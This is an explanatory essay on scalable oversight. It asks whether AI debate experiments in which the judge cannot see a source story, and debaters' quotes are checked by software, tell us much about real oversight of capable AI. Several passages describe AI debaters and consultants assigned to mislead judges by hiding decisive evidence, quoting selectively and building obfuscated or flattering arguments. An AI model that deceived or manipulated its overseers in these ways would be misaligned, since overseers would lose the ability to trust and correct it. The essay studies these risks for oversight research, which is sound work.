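# Does a checkable source text make AI debate experiments unrepresentative of real oversight?

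## How debate experiments with a hidden story work

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their overseers, a problem studied in the field of scalable oversight. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

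When companies train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. If people cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training rewards the model for sounding true. Debate adds a second, equally able model to look for flaws that the judge would miss.

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see the question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then names a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider everything about every destination,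 only to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to assess. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They leave it to experiments to determine whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

They also prove that in an idealised version, where the judge is a fast computer program and the debaters play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who checks a single submitted answer can settle only problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

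Irving and colleagues' one experiment already hid the source from the judge. Two agents argued over a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels they revealed. With six pixels, the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. For questions about material too large to show the judge, Irving and colleagues let debaters reveal small parts of it, provided they cannot falsify what they reveal.

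### Why researchers hide the source

A test of debate needs questions that the judge cannot answer alone, or the debaters would have nothing to add. The experimenter must also know the right answers to score the judge, which rules out questions beyond all human expertise. Experimenters usually meet both requirements with sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, in which they give questions that experts can answer to a judge who lacks something the experts have.

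In some experiments, the debaters can read a privileged source, a text that settles the question, but the judge cannot. This is an information gap. Other experiments have an ability gap, which is a difference in reasoning, skill or background knowledge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but is a weaker model than the one that produced the answer.

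The two best-known studies with positive results both use an information gap. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the hidden-story design in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, relying mainly on human debaters to stand in for future AI systems. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced them with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Khan and colleagues give two practical reasons for hiding the document. First, a judge who can see the whole problem may ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge, whereas a judge without the document has to use what the debaters supply. Second, the design lets experimenters use the strongest available model as judge, which mattered because the weaker models of the time were poor at weighing arguments.

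### Where the questions come from

Both studies took their stories and questions from *QuALITY* (2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Pang, Parrish and colleagues built it to test whether language models could understand a long document as a whole. Hired writers read each text in full and wrote ten questions about it, each with four options.

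Two groups of readers then tried the questions. Three to five people read the text with no time limit, chose an answer, and reported whether the question had a single clear answer and which wrong option was most tempting (the "best distractor"). Five other people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong, and about half of the questions in the dataset are hard. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample to fresh readers with unlimited time, the majority answer was right for 93.5% of the sampled questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

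The debate researchers filtered the questions further, keeping only hard ones about short stories from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, because general knowledge is little help with the plot of an obscure invented story. They also required every unhurried reader to have found the right answer, and they dropped questions that seemed to need only a sentence or two of context because, as Michael and colleagues explain, a single quotation could too easily settle them. The debates used two of each remaining question's four options, the right answer and the best distractor. For the trials with human judges, Khan and colleagues used each story only once, so that no judge could carry knowledge of the plot between sessions. That left them 200 usable questions.

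### One session from start to finish

One debate from Khan and colleagues' human trial is about the role of a character named Teena in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers describe her as the friend and neighbour of another character, Eddie. In the correct answer, she joins him on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy lunch. In the wrong answer, he spends the hike teaching her about isotopes.

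Two copies of the same model receive the full story, the question and one answer each to defend. Their instructions are otherwise the same and don't reveal which answer is right. The judge sees the question and both answers, but not the story. In each of three rounds, the debaters write at the same time, up to 150 words each, having seen only the earlier rounds. For each turn, the model drafts 16 arguments, and another model, which hasn't seen the story either, picks the one most likely to persuade a judge.

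Debaters put special tags around any passage they quote. A program checks whether the passage exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified or unverified. A passage in ordinary quotation marks without the tags isn't checked and counts as unverified. Human judges see verified quotes in green and unverified ones in yellow. Model judges see tags showing whether each quote is verified, along with an instruction not to trust anything unverified.

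A match shows only that the quoted words appear in the story. In the Teena debate, the debater defending the wrong answer quoted Eddie explaining how scientists make elements radioactive. The opponent replied that this conversation took place at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The debaters spent the remaining rounds arguing about whether the timing mattered.

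At the end, the judge divides 100% between the two answers in steps of five points, but cannot choose 50%, and writes an explanation. The judge in this case put 85% on the correct answer, having noticed that the talk of isotopes seemed to belong to the dinner. Model judges reason in writing and then name an answer. They judge every transcript twice, the second time with the answers in reverse order, because models tend to favour answers in a particular position.

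Michael and colleagues ran a looser version. Their debaters wrote up to 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be certified quotes. The judge could put questions to them after each round, and the judge also decided when to stop. Left to run indefinitely, such a debate could reveal the whole story and close the gap altogether, so the scoring rule charged for length. A judge who continued the debate *t* times and ended with probability *p* on the right answer scored

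log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*

A judge who continues twice and then stops with 90% confidence in the right answer scores about −0.25. If that 90% is on the wrong answer, the score is about −3.4, so false confidence lowers the score far more than an extra round does.

### What debate is compared with

The simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the two options. It shows how often the judge can choose correctly using just guesswork and prior knowledge.

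Consultancy is a harder test, in which a single expert with access to the story, the consultant, argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. Both studies used the assigned version, where the consultant is given an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge does not know when. The consultant may write twice as much per round as each debater, so the judge gets the same amount of text as in a debate. Open consultancy instead lets the consultant argue for whichever answer it believes.

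Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a knowledgeable system may be trying to mislead the person scoring it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in everyday AI use, where a person must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

Michael and colleagues chose a pair of transcripts to illustrate how the two formats can lead to different outcomes. In the story, "The Cool War", a Soviet spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the judge has to decide why. The correct answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the distractor is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. In the debate, the judge at first put 70% on the distractor. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen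 car. After three rounds, the judge put 99% on the correct answer.

In the consultancy, which lasted eleven speeches, the expert had to defend the distractor. The judge asked for evidence on the other side, for the opening and closing lines of the story, and for anything on Pashkov's real intentions. The expert supplied a lot of text but never produced the passage about the stolen car. The judge finally assigned 60% probability to the wrong answer and remarked that the expert might be hiding evidence.

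### The two main studies

Michael and colleagues collected their sessions between February and August 2023. The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and revealed about 3.5% of the story, while consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

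The statistical evidence for the margin is weak. The researchers added consultancy only in June, so the mix of participants differed between the formats. After they adjusted for differences between judges, the *p*-value rose to 0.0487, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. When the language model GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human experts did, and it was bad at defending wrong answers.

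The size of the information gap may matter too. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one- and two-turn debates on the same dataset and found no significant benefit. Their judges could look at the passage for 90 seconds. Michael and colleagues suspect that those judges learned more from skimming the passage than from the debaters' snippets, though the earlier debates were also shorter and judges could not ask questions.

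Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when models debated than in consultancy. Their main human trial had 21 paid judges, 47 questions and 953 judgements, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the expert. Human judges were 88% accurate in debate and 78% in consultancy. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the figures were 76% and 54%. Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy.

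| Judge's accuracy | Michael and colleagues, human judges | Khan and colleagues, human judges | Khan and colleagues, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | not run | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 84% | 88% | 76% |
| With the story | about 92.5% (estimate) | at least 89% (from the dataset's readers) | 92.5% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from. As debaters became better at winning, model judges became more accurate, because the side defending the right answer improved more. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

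To express such results on one scale, researchers use the performance gap recovered. It is the share of the distance between a weak baseline and a ceiling that a protocol closes:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Khan and colleagues' model judge scored 48% when answering directly (the baseline) and 92.5% with the story (the ceiling). When it read only the debate, it scored 75.6% before rounding. Debate therefore gave the judge (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 27.6 / 44.5, or about 62%, of the benefit of reading the story. Khan and colleagues report about 60% on a larger set of 400 questions.

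Khan and colleagues limit their findings to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a similar reservation from 2024 about experiments on QuALITY. Does checking quotations against a document give the honest side an advantage that it would not have in research, in policy or on superhuman tasks? If so, how much can we learn from judges' accuracy in hidden-story debates about using debate to supervise AI on such work?

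## The case that a checkable document flatters debate

Debate can help a judge only if arguing for a true answer is easier than arguing for a false one. Khan and colleagues found that models won more often when they defended the right answer. Critics object that the design of the experiments produced much of this advantage.

In a hidden-story debate, a liar cannot pass off invented evidence, because software checks every quotation. The story contains everything there is to know about its characters, and no outside fact can prove it wrong. Several careful readers have already agreed on the right answer. The judge can reason roughly as well as the debaters and lacks only the text.

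Few of the questions where people will want help overseeing AI have all these features, and some have none. If the objection is right, the judges' high accuracy shows that debate is a good way to get facts out of a document the judge hasn't read, but it is much weaker evidence that debate would expose a false scientific theory or a harmful policy proposal.

### Four features that help the honest side

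The quote checker stops debaters from inventing quotes from the story, though they can still say false things in their own words. Without verified evidence, Khan and colleagues write, a debater with the wrong answer "could simply create an alternative narrative", and a judge who hadn't read the story could not find out. In the debate about Teena, for example, the dishonest debater could have made up a scene in which Eddie explains isotopes during the hike. The honest debater would have denied that the scene existed, and the judge would have had only one debater's word against the other's.

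A verified quote from the story comes close to proving a fact, because the story is fiction. If the narrator places the talk about isotopes at dinner, it happened at dinner. Characters can still lie or be mistaken, so the debaters sometimes have to interpret a quote. If the source were a newspaper archive, the same check would show only that somebody had once made the claim. The story is also complete and short, so both debaters can read all of it. If one says that no passage supports the other's answer, the other can search the whole text for one.

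Khan and colleagues also chose questions with agreed answers. Besides filtering on readers' accuracy and agreement, they required the question writer's answer to match the readers' majority answer. For the human trials, they also removed by hand any questions that made no sense with two options. They recommend this kind of filtering because it protects experiments from "debates on unresolvable topics".

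Michael and colleagues point out that the judge's task was much simpler because judges had to pick the answer that the question writer had marked as correct. A debate about an ambiguous question therefore became one about what the writer had in mind. Some ambiguity survived the filters. When the debaters rated the official answers afterwards, they called 10% completely arguable and another 3% more likely wrong than right. Michael and colleagues note that with a real user, the right reading of an ambiguous question would depend on that person's situation, goals and values.

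Finally, the judge could understand the text but has no access to it. Khan and colleagues say in their abstract that the non-experts lack the information "but are otherwise as capable". Once the honest debater quotes the right passage, the judge can understand it as well as anyone. By contrast, someone overseeing a system with superhuman abilities might see every line of its work and still be unable to follow it.

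An experimenter could remove these features one at a time. Without the checker, the judge would lose certified quotes but would still be unable to read the story. Letting the judge read the story would close the access gap and make the checker almost unnecessary, since the judge could look up quotes directly. If a stack of conflicting research papers replaced the story, the checker would work as well as before, but a verified quote would be much weaker evidence.

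Certified quotes and the story's authority affect verification because they determine whether a judge can trust a quote and what the quote proves. The access gap comes from hiding the document from the judge. The choice of questions is a separate matter, although questions with agreed answers are much easier to find when a short text settles them.

Reliable verification flatters debate by limiting what a liar can do, which raises the judge's accuracy, while hiding the document lowers the unaided score that debate has to beat. Khan and colleagues' model judge did no better than guessing on its own, so almost any informative extract would have helped. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage on these stories weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gains come from "evidence retrieval rather than better verification".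 *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on combining human and AI judgements, similarly interprets the earlier experiments as showing that debate helped when the debaters knew more than the judge and helped little when they did not.

The comparison with consultancy removes part of this problem, because consultants also had a hidden story and a quote checker, and judges still did worse with them than with debaters. However, consultancy is particularly weak when one text holds the decisive evidence, because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer can leave that evidence out. Khan and colleagues reviewed every wrong verdict in their human trial and found that in 74% of those from consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of the consultant. An opponent who can quote the missing passage helps the judge, but how much depends on how often such a passage exists.

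### Who raises the objection

The researchers who ran the experiments made many of these points themselves. Michael and colleagues say they tested only a limited kind of expertise gap and do not know whether the result would hold for larger gaps in knowledge or for differences in reasoning and persuasion. They also warn that debate might work differently on questions that draw on much more scientific knowledge, or on political and ethical questions. Julian Michael repeated the caveat in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describing the result as "only on one domain".

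A reader made a similar complaint in an online discussion of Khan and colleagues' paper. The reader thought the abstract claimed too much because it reported that debate helps people and models answer questions, without saying that the questions were about hidden stories. The reader added that the experiment treats AI systems and judges as equally intelligent, which may not be true of future systems. They suggested a test on physics questions with a clearly weaker model as judge, using that judge's unaided answers as the baseline. One of the researchers agreed to add caveats, and the published abstract names the dataset.

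Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the judge in the story experiments as "artificially" limited to short verified quotes. In theory, debate should help a judge check work that is too difficult for the judge to do alone. Experiments in which the judge lacks only a document provide little evidence of whether debate does this. Kenton and colleagues argue that superhuman systems will probably also exceed people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, so experiments should include those gaps between debaters and judges. When they ran such experiments, debate's advantage over direct answering mostly shrank or disappeared.

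The company's statement of its safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), treats the choice of gap between the AI and the judge as a trade-off. Hiding information from the judge clearly represents something that the AI knows and the judge does not, but it doesn't reduce the judge's ability to reason. Using a weaker model as judge captures more of the gap that people will face, but that model may follow arguments too poorly to give a useful verdict, and its weaknesses may not resemble a person's. A disappointing result with a weak judge is therefore also hard to interpret.

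The objection has also changed how researchers design experiments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a study that deliberately gave the debaters no privileged source. Its debaters were stronger models than its AI judges, and its human judges were not experts in the subjects. The paper argues that stronger systems differ from their judges in many ways at once, including persuasiveness, while a hidden document reduces the difference to a single factor. It describes the earlier debaters as having "privileged access to ground-truth answers", which slightly overstates their advantage, since they had the story but not the answer key. However, the questions in those experiments were filtered so carefully that a capable reader of the story could usually work out the answer.

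### A simple model of what quotes contribute

A small model shows how the features work together. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Suppose the honest debater has a convincing genuine quote with probability *h*, and the dishonest debater has one with probability *d*. If only one side has such a quote, the judge chooses that side. If both or neither do, the judge flips a coin. The judge's accuracy is then

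accuracy = 1/2 + (*h* − *d*)/2

With *h* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.3, the judge is right 75% of the time. If the two sides' chances are independent, the 75% breaks down as follows.

| Who has a convincing quote | Share of debates | Judge is right | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the honest side | 56% | always | 56 points |
| Only the dishonest side | 6% | never | 0 points |
| Both sides | 24% | half the time | 12 points |
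| Neither side | 14% | half the time | 7 points |

Without the checker, both debaters can make up whatever quotes they need. Each side then always has a convincing quote, so *h* and *d* both equal 1 and accuracy falls to 50%. If only the dishonest debater fabricates quotes, *h* stays at 0.8 while *d* rises to 1. A judge who kept trusting quotes would be right only 40% of the time. A sensible judge would ignore them, which would bring accuracy back to 50%.

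The judge has to learn something from the arguments to do better than that. Suppose that when quotes do not settle the matter, the judge weighs the arguments instead of flipping a coin, and is right with probability *a*. With working quotes and *a* = 0.7, accuracy rises from 75% to about 83%. If both sides can fabricate quotes, accuracy is *a*, or 70%.

On a question with no certifiable evidence, the judge's accuracy depends entirely on *a*, which can't be inferred from the judge's overall score in a hidden-story debate. For example, a judge would also score about 83% if the honest side had a good quote less often (*h* = 0.6) but the judge was better at weighing arguments (*a* = 0.9). The two judges would score the same on stories, but the second would do much better on questions with no certifiable evidence. If the debaters' reasoning is too hard for the judge to follow, *a* may be close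 to 0.5.

The model can also include a source that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that on a fraction *r* of questions the source favours the false answer, so that the two sides swap their chances of finding a convincing quote. With the coin-flipping judge, accuracy becomes

accuracy = 1/2 + (1 − 2*r*)(*h* − *d*)/2

For a short story, *r* is close to zero, because the story determines what is true. If the source is wrong on one question in five, the original 75% drops to 65%, even though every quote is genuine.

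The model leaves out most of what happens in a debate, but it matches how the judges said they worked. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through Khan and colleagues' project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes to decide.

The experiments also show that the honest side's advantage was far from complete, so *h* in the model was well below 1. Poor choice of quotes by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' human-judged debates. In 26% of them, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes.

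The source text also helped the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues recommend this dataset partly because a long story offers many quotes that make the best distractor look true. On other datasets, such as general-knowledge tests, their models often gave up defending wrong answers, which would have made the judge's task too easy. The choice of dataset therefore raised *d* in one respect, while the quote checker lowered it in another.

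A checker cannot reduce *d* to zero, because a debater can mislead with genuine quotes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes a related point about oversight in general, that the framing of truthful evidence can affect how people interpret it even when a protocol leads to the right verdict on the claim. In the Teena debate, the honest side could answer a genuine but misleading quote because it could quote the rest of the story just as easily.

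### What other kinds of question lack

Scalable oversight is most needed for tasks without an answer key. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a study of training models with a weaker AI judge, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give the examples of open-ended research, summarising long or complex material, and making decisions that involve value judgements and trade-offs. They point out that if the right answers were available, developers would train on them directly and would not need the judge. The table compares a hidden story with three kinds of question.

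| Question | Can software certify the evidence? | Is there a complete, authoritative source? | Is there an agreed answer? | Does the judge lack only access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story | Yes | Yes | Yes, after filtering | Yes |
| Research | Yes, for published text and data | No | Often not | Rarely |
| Policy | For past facts, but not for forecasts or values | No | No | Rarely |
| Beyond human expertise | Only in part | Usually not | No | No |

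#### A research question

In a debate about whether an existing drug slows Alzheimer's disease, software could check every quotation against the published papers, so neither side could invent a trial. But in a large literature, some small trials will find a benefit by chance, and the dishonest debater could quote one of them accurately. The honest debater would then have to explain why a larger trial deserves more weight, or why a flaw in the small trial's design matters, and there may be no passage anywhere that says so.

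The literature is also incomplete. In a debate about a short story, both debaters have read the whole text, so if neither can find a passage that contradicts a claim, the judge has good reason to think none exists. In the drug debate, they may fail to find a contradicting trial because nobody has run one. The papers can also be wrong, and in the same direction if they share a mistaken assumption.

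The amount of material matters as well. Khan and colleagues used stories of about 8,000 tokens, and they leave open whether their results would extend to debates that quote from the scientific literature. An honest debater with thousands of papers to search may miss the decisive one. The judge may also need statistical training to see why one trial is better than another, and a judge without it could read a quoted methods section and still be unable to assess the evidence.

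#### A policy question

Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge people for driving into its centre. Debaters could quote traffic counts, pollution readings and reports from cities that already have a charge, and software could confirm the quotes. But the decision also depends on forecasts of how drivers and shops will respond, which can't be checked against any document in advance, and on how much weight to give cleaner air compared with the cost to people who have to drive to work. Two well-informed people could therefore accept every quoted fact and still disagree about whether to introduce the charge.

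An experimenter who keeps only questions with agreed answers would have to exclude subjective ones. Kenton and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that subjective areas have no "objective truth anchor", and that an AI judge may find it much harder there to tell sound reasoning from arguments that are only persuasive or flattering.

Judges of a policy question also bring their own opinions. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge's starting estimate was between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, because nobody has strong views about the plot of an unfamiliar story. They did not test whether debate still works when a judge starts out firmly on one side. They also suggest that debaters might persuade a judge to accept a framing that leads to an answer against the judge's own interests. In the road charge example, a debater might get the judge to treat the whole decision as a question about traffic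 speed, even if every quote in the debate were genuine.

#### A question beyond human expertise

Some work by highly capable systems would still produce a text to quote from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of an AI writing a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it all, but a second AI could point to a possible flaw in a few lines, and a person could quickly decide whether it was one.

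Certified quotes would work well in a debate about a contract. However, the contract's text may not be enough to judge whether the contract is good, because that depends on what the clients wanted, which the text may not record. Quotes also work best when the flaw fits into a few lines. If the problem came from how dozens of distant clauses interact, the judge could read all of them and still not see it.

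Other knowledge has no text behind it. Khan and colleagues mention "parametric knowledge", which a model absorbs in training and stores in its parameters, the numerical values inside it. Such knowledge may be hard to cite, and there may be no tool to verify it. For example, a model trained on data about millions of molecules might correctly predict that a new compound is poisonous but be unable to point to any document or short chain of reasoning that shows why.

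Michael and colleagues describe a similar limit. Their debaters could settle a question with a few short passages, but some knowledge comes from a great many examples and may have no short justification. They suggest expert intuition, knowledge of a language and practical know-how as possible examples. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* likewise predicts that some of an AI's reasons cannot be put into words, because they rest on statistical patterns or on concepts with no concise description.

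In such a debate, the honest debater could be at a disadvantage, because the one who is right about the compound has almost nothing to quote, while the opponent can cite a textbook rule that usually holds but fails in this case. If *h* were 0.1 and *d* were 0.3, a judge who relied on quotes would be right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Long arguments create another difficulty. Before the story experiments, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates at OpenAI, mostly about counterintuitive physics problems, and found what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater would build an argument with many steps. Both sides would know the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently say which step contained the mistake, so the honest debater had no specific error to show the judge.

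Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their own debates. They also list several differences between the two sets of experiments, including that the physics debaters had no quoted evidence to ground their arguments. A debater can often end a dispute about what happens in a story by quoting the relevant passage, but a long physical or mathematical argument may offer no similar way to end a dispute. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has since written that later oversight experiments were "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". The rarity of obfuscated arguments in debates about short stories is therefore little reason to expect them to be rare in debates about work that no human can check.

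## The case that real oversight would also rest on checkable evidence

Defenders of the hidden-story experiments accept that the quote checker helps the honest side. But they argue that debate has always depended on the judge being able to check something, so an experiment with nothing to check would test a different method. They also expect people who oversee advanced AI to have evidence they can check.

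The objection has four parts: software certifies the quotes, the story is a complete and undisputed authority, the judge lacks only access to the text, and the questions have agreed answers. The defence works well against the point about certified quotes, but much less well against the point about the source's authority.

### Why a debate needs a claim the judge can settle

In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debate continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess correctly. The losing side then gives up, because nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a good enough reason to stop, because in the holiday example the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and sure of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

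Debate therefore works only if the two sides can reach a claim that the judge can settle. This is why debaters must not be able to fake the parts of a source they reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if no one ever reveals the coin.

The last claim does not have to be about a text. One of their examples is counting the prime numbers below some very large number. Suppose the limit is a million. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After about twenty steps they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only has to add and subtract.

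Irving and colleagues hope that something similar could work even when the judge doesn't understand the subject. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater says a particular step is the first mistake. The debate narrows until both sides accept three statements full of unfamiliar terms and disagree only about whether a fourth follows from them. Someone with basic mathematical training could check that inference without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect this example to leave readers uneasy, and don't claim to know whether people can make such checks reliably. They also note that much human reasoning uses complex concepts in ways nobody can formalise, and such reasoning may never reduce to a step the judge can check.

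This is a good answer to the complaint about certified quotes, because if debate needs a final claim that the judge can settle, the quote checker supplies something every version of the method requires. But the method requires much less than a story provides. The judge only has to be able to settle one final claim that bears on the original question. With prime numbers, arithmetic guarantees that a dispute over the total can be narrowed to a single number, but a dispute over whether a drug slows Alzheimer's disease may not narrow to any one fact in a published paper.

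### The image game

In the same paper's digit experiment, Irving and colleagues hid the picture from the judge. Debate is meant for systems more capable than their judge, but in 2018 AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so the researchers gave the debaters information the judge lacked as a substitute for better reasoning.

Their pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in white on a black background. The researchers first trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen white pixels. In the game, one agent claims the true digit and the other claims a false one. They take turns revealing one white pixel each, for a total of four or six. Neither can misreport a pixel, but the liar can choose pixels that fit the false digit. The judge then picks whichever of the two digits better matches the revealed pixels.

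The liar was a strong opponent. For each move, a search program simulated 10,000 continuations of the game and tested them on the judge itself, so the liar could look for pixels that would fool this network. The honest agent had the same help. The debate counted as a success only if the honest agent beat all nine possible false digits, each in a separate game.

Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

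| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar names no digit | Debate, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The agents could show only true pixels in both versions, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the commitment. With four pixels, the commitment accounts for about 25 of the 37 points that debate added. A liar who has to defend one definite claim has fewer ways to avoid being refuted. The result supports the defence, because it suggests that the honest side gains from the structure of a debate as well as from certified evidence.

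Most of the lies that succeeded passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the agents could reveal only white pixels. An honest agent could have ruled out an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white stroke, but the rules did not allow it. The judge saw only genuine pixels and was still wrong, because neither agent could present the decisive evidence.

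They proposed a second game for people that is closer to ordinary argument. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The debaters can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would leave some green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals.

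Most of the claims in such a debate never need checking. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel and Bob knows it, he can win by revealing the pixel. If he doesn't, the judge can take his silence as an admission that she is right. Being able to check one fact can therefore deter lying throughout a long argument. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, but they left formal tests to later work.

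Both games share the other features critics object to. A picture is complete, nobody disputes what its pixels show, every question has a known answer, and the judge would not need a debate if it could see the image. The games show why debaters need some evidence they cannot fake, but are no better than the stories as a guide to what happens when the evidence is incomplete or contested.

### What would take the place of the story

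Khan and colleagues expect debates that are useful in practice to be "grounded in verifiable evidence", such as quotations from trusted sources or data. The evidence would vary with the subject, so a debate about physics might rest on experimental results and one about mathematics might need access to simulators. Michael and colleagues have similar expectations, including that debates about computer programs would involve running code.

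If real oversight would also rest on checkable evidence, the quote checker is a simple early example of a tool that real debates would have. This prediction is plausible because people who settle technical disputes already look up records, run programs and repeat measurements, and there is no obvious reason for overseers of AI to do otherwise.

However, a tool that verifies evidence perfectly can still help one side of a debate much more than the other. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a program sorts lists correctly. If the program has a bug, the honest debater can supply a list that it sorts wrongly, and the judge can run the program to confirm the mistake. If it has no bug, the honest debater can't prove this with any single run. The judge can only observe that the other debater hasn't produced a list that the program sorts wrongly, and decide how much weight to give that failure.

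A certified experimental result can still be wrong, as can a certified quote from a newspaper archive. Quoting "trusted sources" works only if the judge already knows which sources to trust, and the two sides often disagree about that. Khan and colleagues predict that real debates will have evidence to check, but not that it will be as conclusive as a line from a story, and they tested only stories.

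### Judging a system that knows more

A defender can also question whether the access gap is artificial. Language models take in far more text during training than any person could read, so their overseers will often lack information that the models have. Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story from judges comes closer to judging "systems which are much more knowledgeable than oneself" than the earlier experiments did, because judges in those experiments could skim the passage. They think this matters if we are to learn anything about highly capable AI from the results.

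They also point out that the stories were much too long to fit into the debates, as the material behind a hard scientific question would be. Their judges usually reached a verdict after seeing only a few per cent of a story, which the researchers find promising for subjects where the judge could never learn all the relevant material.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes some of debate's success on hidden stories to finding evidence. An overseer with ten thousand pages of company records and one afternoon needs the same kind of help, so these experiments may still partly represent real oversight. If two opposed systems reliably point the overseer to the important pages, they have been useful, even if the overseer could have understood those pages without them.

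The comparison works best for an overseer who lacks time or access but is otherwise competent. We can learn little from it about one who could read the decisive page without understanding it. Michael and colleagues accept this limit and say only that their questions "share some properties" with those that would matter in practice.

### What a hidden document gives the experimenter

Other arguments for the design are practical. It meets three conditions that are surprisingly hard to combine: the experimenter knows the right answer, the judge doesn't, and the judge can still reason normally.

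Keeping judges ignorant is especially hard when researchers need many judgements. Michael and colleagues note that a judge should ideally know as little as possible about the topic, but that people learn about it as they judge debates. With fiction, the experimenter can move on to another story. Michael and colleagues expect suitable questions and judges to be hard to find in other fields.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* faced this difficulty when it ran debates without a privileged source. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements by hand, about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know much about. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The researchers also had to record what each judge believed beforehand, to separate the effect of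 the debate from existing knowledge. Even on these topics, one AI judge, GPT-5.2, chose the true statement about 85% of the time before reading any debate, which left debate little room to help.

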